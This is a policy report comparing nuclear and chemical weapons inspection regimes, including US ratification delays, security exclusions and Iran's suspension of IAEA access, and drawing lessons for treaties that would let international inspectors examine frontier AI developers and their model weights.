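After the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, some of it close to buildings that inspectors had been visiting. In 1997 the agency therefore approved the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. States that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear work, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can usually visit a declared location with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice.

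The protocol also changed what happens when a state doesn't answer. Under Article 11, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), an inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects that person within three months, so silence is deemed consent. If the IAEA sends a notification by registered mail on March 1, the protocol treats it as received seven days later, on March 8, and the state has until June 8 to reject the inspector. After that, the state must issue any visa within a month of a request, so a request made on June 8 would require a visa by July 8.

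Deemed consent mainly prevents states from obstructing by delay, since they can still refuse or answer before the deadline. But three months would be a long wait in AI, where METR completed its November study of Anthropic in eleven weeks. An AI treaty could copy the default and shorten the deadline to two weeks, or have states clear a list of inspectors in advance.

Neither text gives parliaments a role in designating inspectors, which officials normally handle. A legislature that approved the treaty may never learn which inspectors its government rejected.

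### The US Additional Protocol

The United States has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige it to admit inspectors. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept them at civil plants anyway, to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. That offer became a treaty in 1980. The United States signed its Additional Protocol for the same reason on June 12, 1998, but took more than ten and a half years to bring it into force.

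| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | June 12, 1998 | | |
| President sends the protocol to the Senate | May 9, 2002 | 1,427 | Executive |
| Senate consents | March 31, 2004 | 692 | Senate, though the executive was late with a draft law |
| Implementing legislation becomes law | December 18, 2006 | 992 | Congress |
| Protocol enters into force | January 6, 2009 | 750 | Executive, partly to meet the Senate's conditions |

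The two executive stages took 2,177 days, or 56 percent of the total, and the two legislative stages took 1,684 days, or 44 percent. The longest wait was for the signed protocol to be submitted to the Senate. Bill Clinton's administration held it for its last two and a half years without submitting it, and George W. Bush's administration took almost 16 months to submit it.

The executive branch also accounted for part of the Senate's 692 days. The protocol needed implementing legislation, partly because it covers private sites, and the administration did not send Congress a draft until November 2003, 18 months after it sent the protocol itself. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on January 29, 2004, and approved the protocol by 19 votes to none on March 4, according to its report, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). The full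 Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority, took it up by unanimous consent on March 31, according to the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

Congress's delay over the next 992 days is harder to excuse. Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's chairman, had introduced the draft law in December 2003 at the administration's request (Lugar (2004)). It became law three years later, as part of a bill on nuclear trade with India. The Senate had already agreed to the inspections, but the government lacked the powers to carry them out until this law passed.

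The last two years were spent largely on regulations. As a condition of its consent, the Senate had required the president to certify that procedures for protecting secrets during inspections would be ready in time. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* explains that five departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore had to adopt new rules. The Senate had tried to limit the delay by accepting a promise that the rules would be in force within 180 days after the protocol took effect. Bush made that promise in a letter of December 30, 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force*, and signed the instrument of ratification the same day (Perino, 2009, *Statement by Press Secretary Dana Perino*). The Senate's conditions probably weren't the main cause of the wait, since a Commerce Department official had told senators that the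 protocol would not take effect until his department had published its final rules.

Other countries were faster. The James Martin Center's table of dates shows that Japan took 377 days from signature to entry into force, although it had to open its whole nuclear industry. China took a little over three years, France more than five and a half, and Russia about seven and a half. The US delay did little direct harm, because the IAEA already had the right to inspect listed American plants and had no reason to search a declared nuclear power for a secret weapons program. A similar delay in an AI treaty would matter far more, because several of the leading frontier developers are American.

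### The national security exclusion

The United States accepted the full text of the model protocol but added a clause that substantially weakens it. Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, lets the government deny inspectors access to any activity, place or information with "direct national security significance." The government alone decides what qualifies. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, told the committee that the United States could use the exclusion without explanation and that the IAEA had no right to challenge it.

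The department whose secrets are at stake decides whether to use the exclusion. In April 2002, the US ambassador to the IAEA wrote to the agency that his government would make "full and repeated use" of it. For example, the government would prevent inspectors from taking environmental samples, such as soil or dust that might contain traces of uranium, at any current or former weapons production site.

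If a building holds both secret and ordinary work, the government can instead allow managed access. Staff might clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors arrive. All states that adopt the protocol may use managed access to protect commercial secrets, but unlike the exclusion, managed access must still let inspectors do their job.

There was a good case for the exclusion, because inspectors who learned how to build a warhead could spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain, and the Senate might have rejected a protocol without it. Even so, the result was modest. From 1993 until the Senate's vote, the IAEA had carried out inspections in the United States only at the government's request, to check nuclear material that the military no longer needed, and the committee expected this to continue.

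The Senate's resolution gave Congress some control over the places open to inspection. The president must notify Congress before adding a location to the list for the IAEA and certify that the addition won't harm national security. Congress can then block the addition by joint resolution, under a fast procedure that dates from the 1980 agreement. Because a joint resolution goes to the president for signature, this power doesn't conflict with *INS v. Chadha*, which struck down vetoes by Congress alone. The president must also tell Congress about locations removed from the list, in classified form if necessary.

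An AI inspection law would face the same pressure for an exclusion, because armed forces and intelligence agencies use frontier models. A clause like Article 1.b could let the Defense Department close a data center to inspectors because one tenant does classified work there, even if the developer trains its civilian models in the same building. Notice to Congress would be a useful minimum, because it would let members see whether the excluded sites held most of a company's computing power. A stricter law could require managed access wherever the department could separate classified from civilian work.

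### Iran's law of December 2020

Iran has no recognized right to nuclear weapons, and its basic inspection agreement has been in force since May 15, 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003, but its parliament never ratified it. The government applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and began again in January 2016, under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers.

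President Trump left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. On November 27, 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Four days later, parliament passed a law that required the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran obtained relief from oil and banking sanctions within about two months. The law also ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy, but the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that reviews all legislation, approved it the day after the vote.

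Sanctions remained, and Iran stopped applying the protocol on February 23, 2021, 84 days after the vote. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes this as a suspension at parliament's direction. Inspectors could still visit declared enrichment plants under the 1974 agreement, but they lost the broader declarations and the short-notice visits to other places, such as workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If Iran built extra centrifuges and stored them somewhere undeclared, inspectors at the declared plants might not detect them.

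The government tried to soften the effect by agreeing with the IAEA, two days before the deadline, that surveillance cameras would keep recording for up to three months. Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over if the sanctions were lifted. Members of parliament voted to refer Rouhani to the judiciary over the agreement. Iran and the IAEA extended it for a time, but in 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

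Iran's executive could also weaken inspections without parliament. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, though he acknowledged that the 1974 agreement formally allowed it. The IAEA kept its right to inspect but lost people who knew the plants well, so a treaty that guarantees access should also limit how many inspectors a state can reject.

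### Iran's law of July 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. A ceasefire began on June 24. The next day, Iran's parliament voted without opposition to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into effect on July 2, and the remaining inspectors left the country two days later.

The law made renewed cooperation depend on guarantees for the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and on recognition of its right to enrich uranium. Meanwhile, any inspection would need the approval of the Supreme National Security Council. The president chairs the council, whose members include ministers, military commanders and the speaker of parliament, and its decisions need the supreme leader's confirmation. Parliament therefore set the general rule but left decisions on individual visits to a security body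 over which it had little control.

That arrangement left some flexibility. In August 2025, the council allowed inspectors to watch the refueling of the Bushehr power station. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps toward further inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. A second war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

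By mid-November 2026, inspectors had been without access to Iran's main nuclear sites for more than 16 months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, citing an IAEA document of November 13, reported that they had visited Bushehr in September but no other facility. The agency did not know what had happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level much closer to the 90 percent needed for a bomb than to that of the fuel in ordinary power stations. It had estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms when the first war began, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

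Inspectors have never seen one of Iran's enrichment sites, a new facility at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the site is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), which also points out that failing to verify the stock doesn't prove Iran has diverted it.

The IAEA suggested that its inspectors return gradually. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused on November 15, saying that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He also suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. His government might have refused even without the 2025 law, because two wars had given it other reasons to keep foreigners away from the damage. But the law would make it harder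 for a more willing government to readmit inspectors quickly.

### Quick access and secure access

Iran's 2020 law ended access that the country had been giving inspectors voluntarily, since parliament had never ratified the Additional Protocol. Its other law removed access that Iran was already bound to give under its 1974 agreement. Agreements of this kind last as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the model agreement has no clause that lets a parliament suspend them. A foreign ministry spokesman said on November 9, 2026, that Iran had never stopped fulfilling its obligations.

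The binding agreement has not reopened the sites, but it has made Iran's refusal riskier. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. A government that stops applying an unratified protocol risks less. Ratification thus secured the inspectors' right to enter and gave other governments a legal ground for complaint, but it gave no one the means to enforce access.

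Inspectors gained access much sooner where it did not depend on parliament's approval. Iran began applying the protocol when it signed, while the United States took more than a decade to make the same rights binding. Anthropic's voluntary agreement with METR also started quickly, and it can be ended as easily as Iran's arrangement.

Article 17 of the Additional Protocol lets a state declare that it will apply the protocol provisionally while its legislature considers it, so inspections can start quickly and still gain the security of legislative approval later. A government that signed an AI treaty could do the same for sites under its own control, and ask companies to admit inspectors voluntarily in the meantime. The risk is that provisional access removes the urgency to ratify, as it may have done in Iran, which never ratified the protocol. A fixed end date for provisional access, say two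 years after signature, would force the legislature to decide.

Critics of legislative approval can fairly cite Iran as a warning, because parliament constrained a president who wanted to keep talking to the IAEA. But in the US case the executive also delayed for a long time, and Iran's executive removed experienced inspectors without any vote. Iran is also an imperfect guide to how a freely elected legislature would behave, since the Guardian Council decides who may run for parliament.

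### Why AI models are harder to account for than uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium and plutonium are physical materials that they can weigh. A plant keeps books on what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the books with what is there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for":

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

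For example, a plant might start the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receive 80 and ship 60. Its books should then show 520 kilograms. If inspectors measured 519.5, they would ask whether measurement error could explain the missing half kilogram. Between visits, seals on the containers and cameras in the storeroom help show whether anyone has moved the material.

None of this works for model weights, which are files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If an employee copied it, the original would stay where it was and an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors could count and seal the specialized chips that developers use to train and run models, but they could not learn from a complete count what anyone had computed on the chips.

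The difference matters most after a gap in access. If inspectors return to Iran, they can measure whatever uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms of June 2025, though the stock may be scattered or partly buried. AI inspectors shut out for 16 months would have no such figure. They could reconstruct how many copies of a model had existed and what it had done only if the company had kept complete, unaltered logs. An AI agreement should therefore require developers to preserve logs during any dispute over access, much as Iran's cameras kept recording in 2021. Someone other than the developer should hold a copy of the logs, because the IAEA never gained control of Iran's recordings.

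Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks whether governments keep their promises, whereas an AI inspector would mostly check private companies. This is an advantage within one country, because an inspector with statutory powers could ask a court to order a reluctant company to give them access, which no court in Tehran will do for the IAEA. International AI inspectors would have that help only as long as the government wanted them there. If the government came to regard a developer's models as a military asset, it might protect the company from the inspectors, leaving them in much the same position as the IAEA in Iran.

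## Chemical weapons inspectors in private plants: the conditions set by the US Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest treaty precedent for inspecting AI developers, because its inspectors enter commercial plants that hold trade secrets. The US Senate approved it in April 1997, subject to 28 conditions. In 1998 Congress let the president refuse any inspection on security grounds. Inspectors first entered private American plants in 2000, more than seven years after the United States signed the convention.

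### Routine and challenge inspections

The convention bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses and are made in commercial factories. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and can also be made into mustard gas. Inspectors who visited only army depots could miss a weapons program inside a commercial plant. AI raises a similar problem. A model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone design a poison, and most of the evidence about the model is inside a company.

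The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs the inspectors. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and the OPCW checks the declarations through routine inspections. It can also send samples to a network of independent laboratories, which must take part in its proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

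When inspectors arrive, plant managers have up to three hours to brief them. Inspectors may then ask questions, read records of the declared activities and request photographs, according to guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets them interview any employee and choose what to inspect. But a government representative attends each interview, which may discourage employees from revealing much. The inspectors' final report is confidential.

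In a challenge inspection, one member country accuses another of breaking the convention and names a site to be inspected, declared or not. Only inspectors designated for this work may carry it out. The accused country has no right to refuse, though three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

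### Objecting to a named inspector

Like the nuclear inspection system, the convention treats approving the treaty and accepting each inspector as separate steps. The OPCW sends every member country a list of inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications. A government has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing, and anyone it doesn't reject is considered accepted. Under the nuclear Additional Protocol, governments have three months.

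A government can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection and named the team, the government may not seek to remove anyone from it. This prevents a government from delaying a visit by rejecting inspectors one at a time.

In the United States, the president decides whether to object to an inspector. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the president to give great weight to a reasonable belief that the inspector has supported terrorism, has committed a serious crime, or would endanger the country's security or "economic well-being." No court can review the objection.

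A company has no such right. It learns the inspectors' names from a written notice, which the government should deliver within six hours of hearing about a routine inspection. By then it is too late for the government to object. If an AI treaty used these rules, a developer might discover that an inspector had recently worked for its main rival and be unable to have her replaced. Publishing the full list of inspectors in advance would give companies time to raise such conflicts with their government.

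### From signature to the first private plant

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The United States signs | January 13, 1993 | |
| President Clinton sends the convention to the Senate | November 23, 1993 | 314 days |
| The Senate consents | April 24, 1997 | 1,248 days |
| The implementing act becomes law | October 21, 1998 | 545 days |
| The State Department issues final rules | December 30, 1999 | 435 days |
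| Inspectors visit the first private plants | About May 2000 | 4 to 5 months |

The two stages in Congress took 1,793 days, or 71 percent of the time between signature and the final rules. Congress accounted for 44 percent of the time before the nuclear Additional Protocol entered into force.

Senate leaders scheduled a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention for September 1996. The Committee on Foreign Relations had recommended approval with seven conditions and 11 declarations, according to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. But Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the convention shortly before the scheduled date. The Clinton administration feared defeat and asked the Senate to cancel the vote.

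The administration faced a deadline of April 29, 1997, when the convention would take effect with or without the United States. Only citizens of member countries could become OPCW inspectors. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a leading opponent, introduced a resolution on April 17, and the Senate approved the convention a week later. An AI treaty could create similar pressure by setting a start date and allowing only citizens of member countries to serve as inspectors.

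According to the Congressional Record, months of negotiation produced 33 draft conditions, and the negotiators agreed on 28 of them. The Senate adopted those 28 together and removed the other five. One of the five would have required the president to reject every inspector from countries that the US government considered sponsors of terrorism. Without it, the decision about each inspector was left to the president.

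The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern." The United States ratified the convention on April 25, four days before it took effect.

The government still had no law requiring private companies to admit inspectors, and Congress took another 18 months to pass one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration then proposed rules for industry in July 1999, and the U.S. Department of State completed its own that December. The OPCW was already inspecting chemical companies in other countries. If Congress similarly delayed an AI inspection law, foreign developers would have reason to complain that they had opened their data centers before their American competitors.

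### How the conditions narrowed access

The convention's main text does not allow reservations, which exempt a country from part of a treaty. The Senate objected to this restriction and wrote its demands as conditions that bind the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). They limited the annual US contribution to $25 million, adjusted for inflation, with exceptions. If an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused a financial loss, the OPCW had to waive that person's legal immunity within 270 days. Otherwise the United States would withhold half its contribution, up to $12.5 million a year at the original limit, until the matter was resolved.

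This threat gives the OPCW a strong reason to protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also become cautious about American companies if they feared that a dispute would cost the OPCW money.

The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) also lets a company sue the American government for damages if an inspector discloses the company's secrets. Once the company has presented enough evidence, the government must disprove the claim. If the courts hold the government liable, the act imposes sanctions for at least ten years on the leaker and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. A frontier developer's stolen weights might be worth billions of dollars, and fear of paying a claim that large could make the government reluctant to admit inspectors at all.

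The act also bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. Chemical inspectors need little research data, but an AI developer could apply the term to almost every record of how it trained and tested a model. Congress would have to narrow the exception for research data before using it in an AI law.

An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join the team. Excluding them reassures a company that a weapons inspection will not become a search for pollution violations. AI developers might likewise cooperate more readily if inspectors did not bring officials who were investigating their business practices.

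Two clauses caused more dispute. The Senate required Clinton to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, and Congress repeated the ban in the 1998 act. The convention lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories when they think it necessary, and at least two designated laboratories must analyze them. The American rule therefore requires those laboratories to be in the United States.

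The other disputed clause is in the 1998 act rather than the Senate's 28 conditions. It lets the president refuse any facility inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States," in the words of the U.S. Code. The United States also has a security exception under the nuclear Additional Protocol, but that one is part of its agreement with the IAEA. Congress wrote the chemical exception into domestic law alone, so a president who used it to block a challenge inspection would comply with US law but violate the convention.

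### Whether other countries copied the clauses

Critics said the clauses would weaken inspections everywhere. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, warned Congress that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes" and turn away inspectors whom the United States wanted to send. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reported that supporters of the convention thought blocking a challenge inspection violated one of the treaty's basic premises, and that analyzing samples only in the United States undermined confidence in the results.

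Defenders of the clauses wanted to protect military secrets and confidential business information. The essay argued that the convention already did so, and that the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had accepted its safeguards. Some on the right thought the safeguards were inadequate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* predicted heavy costs for chemical companies and urged the Senate to demand a new treaty.

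A better defense of the Senate's conditions is that the convention might have failed without them. With all 100 senators voting, it needed 67 votes and received 74, so it would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. This argument is a weaker defense of the president's power to refuse inspections, because Congress added that power after the Senate had consented.

The argument that other countries could copy the Senate's conditions is stronger than the evidence that any did. The essay only predicted imitation, and the Congressional Research Service wrote only that the clauses "may also provide an excuse" for other nations. Even a foreign law with the same ban on exporting samples would be weak evidence of copying, because governments have their own reasons to keep industrial secrets at home. The damage to reciprocity is easier to establish, because an American diplomat who demanded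 access to a foreign plant would have to explain why the president could refuse the same request.

### Warrants for business inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution also limits inspections. It protects people from unreasonable government searches, and the courts apply it to businesses as well as homes.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the employees' area of a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained and the inspector had no warrant, so Bill Barlow, who ran the business, turned him away. The law allowed inspections without a warrant, but the Court ruled five to three that the inspector needed either Barlow's consent or a warrant.

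It also made such warrants fairly easy to obtain. The government can get one without suspecting a violation if it shows a judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as a schedule for visiting each type of workplace. The judge can issue the warrant without notifying the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

The Court said a warrant assures the owner that an inspection "is authorized by statute." A president would therefore need Congress to pass a law permitting inspections before sending inspectors into an AI company without its consent.

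In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that laws can sometimes authorize inspections of commercial property without a warrant. By the time it decided *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court had recognized only four "closely regulated" industries to which this exception applied: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

Los Angeles had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. It held that an owner must have a chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before facing a penalty. It added that police who suspect tampering can guard a register until the hearing.

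Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a fifth exception today, because the industry has no long history of close federal supervision. The question is still open, though, because the Court observed in *Dewey* that new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, should not escape warrantless inspections merely because their regulation is recent. Congress would be safer if it provided for warrants anyway. It should also let a developer challenge a demand before daily fines begin, but require it to preserve its logs and model files until a judge decides.

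The chemical weapons law follows the rule in *Barlow's* closely. Under the U.S. Code, an owner can refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason." If the inspection is routine, the government then asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the convention covers the site and that the OPCW followed the proper selection procedure. Most ordinary plants can have only one routine inspection a year. For some types of plant, the law also limits the whole country to 20 routine inspections a year.

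For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant backed by evidence that someone has probably broken the law. Clinton certified this requirement in 1997 to meet one of the Senate's conditions. The warrant requirement could cause trouble if the accusing country relied on intelligence it refused to share with an American judge. The convention partly allows for such rules by letting a country take account of its constitutional obligations on searches. This may be why critics objected less to the warrant requirement than to the president's veto and the ban on exporting samples.

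In the 1998 act, Congress also barred the government from getting around the warrant rules by making companies waive their constitutional rights as a condition of federal contracts. An AI law could omit that protection and require federal contractors to accept inspections. Developers might challenge this in court, and the requirement would not apply to a company that sold nothing to the government.

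### Testing a copy of a model's weights

Suppose the United States joined an AI treaty and Congress copied the chemical clause on samples word for word. An inspector from the treaty's agency in Geneva visits a data center in Texas. She suspects that a model will help with biological weapons if someone removes its safeguards. She wants to test a copy of the weights on the agency's computers, because the developer could watch her prompts or give her a different version of the model if she used its machines.

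Her first problem is whether a copy of the weights counts as a "sample." In chemistry, a sample is usually a small amount of a substance, but a copy of the weights is the whole model, and anyone who stole it could run it. The developer could argue that permission to take samples does not cover a complete copy. Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the term.

If the copy counts as a sample, the inspector can't send it to Geneva or to a rented server in Ireland, even encrypted. But she could test it outside the company's premises on computers in the United States. Under the chemical rules, the developer's staff would normally make the copy while she watched, and two designated laboratories would test it.

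The choice of laboratories would affect how much other countries trusted the result. Two American laboratories that the OPCW has designated, at Edgewood in Maryland and Livermore in California, belong to the US government. If the laboratories used for AI inspections did too, the inspected country would control the test. A laboratory in Virginia that the international agency ran on its own locked computers would comply with the clause and be more independent.

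The inspector would also have to prove that the laboratory had tested the right file. Before leaving Texas, she could compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A common type is 32 bytes long and does not reveal the weights, so she could send it to Geneva. If the laboratory's copy produced the same hash, the agency would know that the files were identical, but not whether the developer was running another model elsewhere.

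The results would be much easier to move than the model. If the inspector collected 50,000 answers of about 1,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they would take up 200 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is 10,000 times larger. It is unclear from the clause whether answers count as samples, so the law should specify this. Most answers could safely leave the country, but some might contain instructions for making a weapon, and a large enough collection could help a competitor train an imitation of the model.

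She might avoid copying the weights by sending prompts from Geneva to the model in Texas. The clause would probably allow this because the weights would stay in Texas. But the developer could again see her questions and control which model answered them, unless the agency had its own secured equipment in the data center.

A ban on exporting weights is easier to justify than the ban on exporting chemical samples, because someone who stole a copy of the weights from a laboratory would have the model itself, whereas a few grams of stolen residue might expose a trade secret. China would probably insist on the same protection for its developers, so the agency would need a secure laboratory in each country with frontier developers. This would cost more than a single laboratory in Geneva but would keep every copy in the country where it was made.

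## How countries would approve a treaty that admits AI inspectors

No government has signed a treaty that would let international inspectors into an AI company. If several governments did, each country's law would largely determine how long the inspectors waited for access. The British government could ratify the treaty within about six weeks without a vote in Parliament. A US president would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and even then a developer could turn the inspectors away until Congress passed a law requiring it to admit them.

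### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI on May 17, 2024. Signatories include the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

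It is unclear how many had done so by December 2026. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the member states' ministers then had to approve it too, according to sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. North Macedonia signed the convention and planned to compare it with national law before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

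The convention doesn't provide for inspectors, so even full ratification would not bring them in. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports periodically to a conference of the parties. The rules apply mainly to public authorities and companies acting for them. They don't cover national defense, and they exempt most research on systems not yet in use, so an unreleased frontier model would usually fall outside the convention.

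The United States and China, home to most of the leading frontier developers, have agreed only to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026. After a summit in Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence."

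Bessent came closest to discussing inspections in a speech on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country would test the other's models under such an exchange.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. No written statement after the talks included the military agreement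 (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so neither country's legislature has a text to approve.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. An earlier commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed the likely topics: how to define a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The commentary did not mention inspections.

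Even the incident channel may depend on legislatures. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create such rules in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. Until it does, the US government could promise to warn China about an escaped AI agent without being told of the escape by the company responsible.

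Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. President Trump's position supports Chan's view, since he has declared, according to VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Cold War is a slightly encouraging precedent, because Washington and Moscow also started with a hotline, in 1963. But they did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty.

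### Draft agreements with inspections

Researchers have gone further than governments. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The coalition would track AI chips and check how they are used, and it could inspect sites where a member suspected violations. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

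Under the MIRI draft, a technical body set up by the coalition would carry out verification. Member countries would therefore presumably let an international staff recruit the inspectors, as the IAEA's members do, and keep the right to reject individuals.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a policy plan by the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar proposal for a treaty that would create an International AI Safety Commission. Neither proposal could settle how countries would ratify its treaty, because each country's own law determines who must approve one.

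A treaty can set the number of ratifications it needs before it takes effect, and a demanding rule can cause decades of delay. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, several of which have never ratified it, so it is still not in force. An AI treaty that required only the United States and China to ratify would be easier to bring into force, although either could still block it.

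### Who has to vote

The table shows how ten governments approve a treaty. The last column assumes that the treaty lets inspectors enter private data centers without the owner's consent.

| Government | Legal source | Who votes | Majority | Deadline | Is a law needed for private sites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (treaty route) | Constitution, Article II | Senate | Two-thirds of senators present | None | Yes |
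| China | Constitution, Article 67, and a 1990 law on treaties | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | More than half of all members | None | Yes, or government regulations |
| United Kingdom | Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 | Nobody has to, but either House can object | Simple majority to object | 21 sitting days | Yes |
| European Union | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 218 | European Parliament and Council | Simple majority in Parliament, usually a qualified majority in the Council | None, unless the two agree on one in an urgent case | Yes, probably an amendment to the AI Act |
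| France | Constitution, Article 53 | Both chambers, by passing a law | Simple majority | None | Usually, in a second law |
| Germany | Basic Law, Article 59 | Bundestag, with the Bundesrat taking part | Simple majority | None | Usually, in a second law |
| Japan | Constitution, Articles 61 and 73 | Both chambers of the Diet | Simple majority | Upper house has 30 days | Yes |
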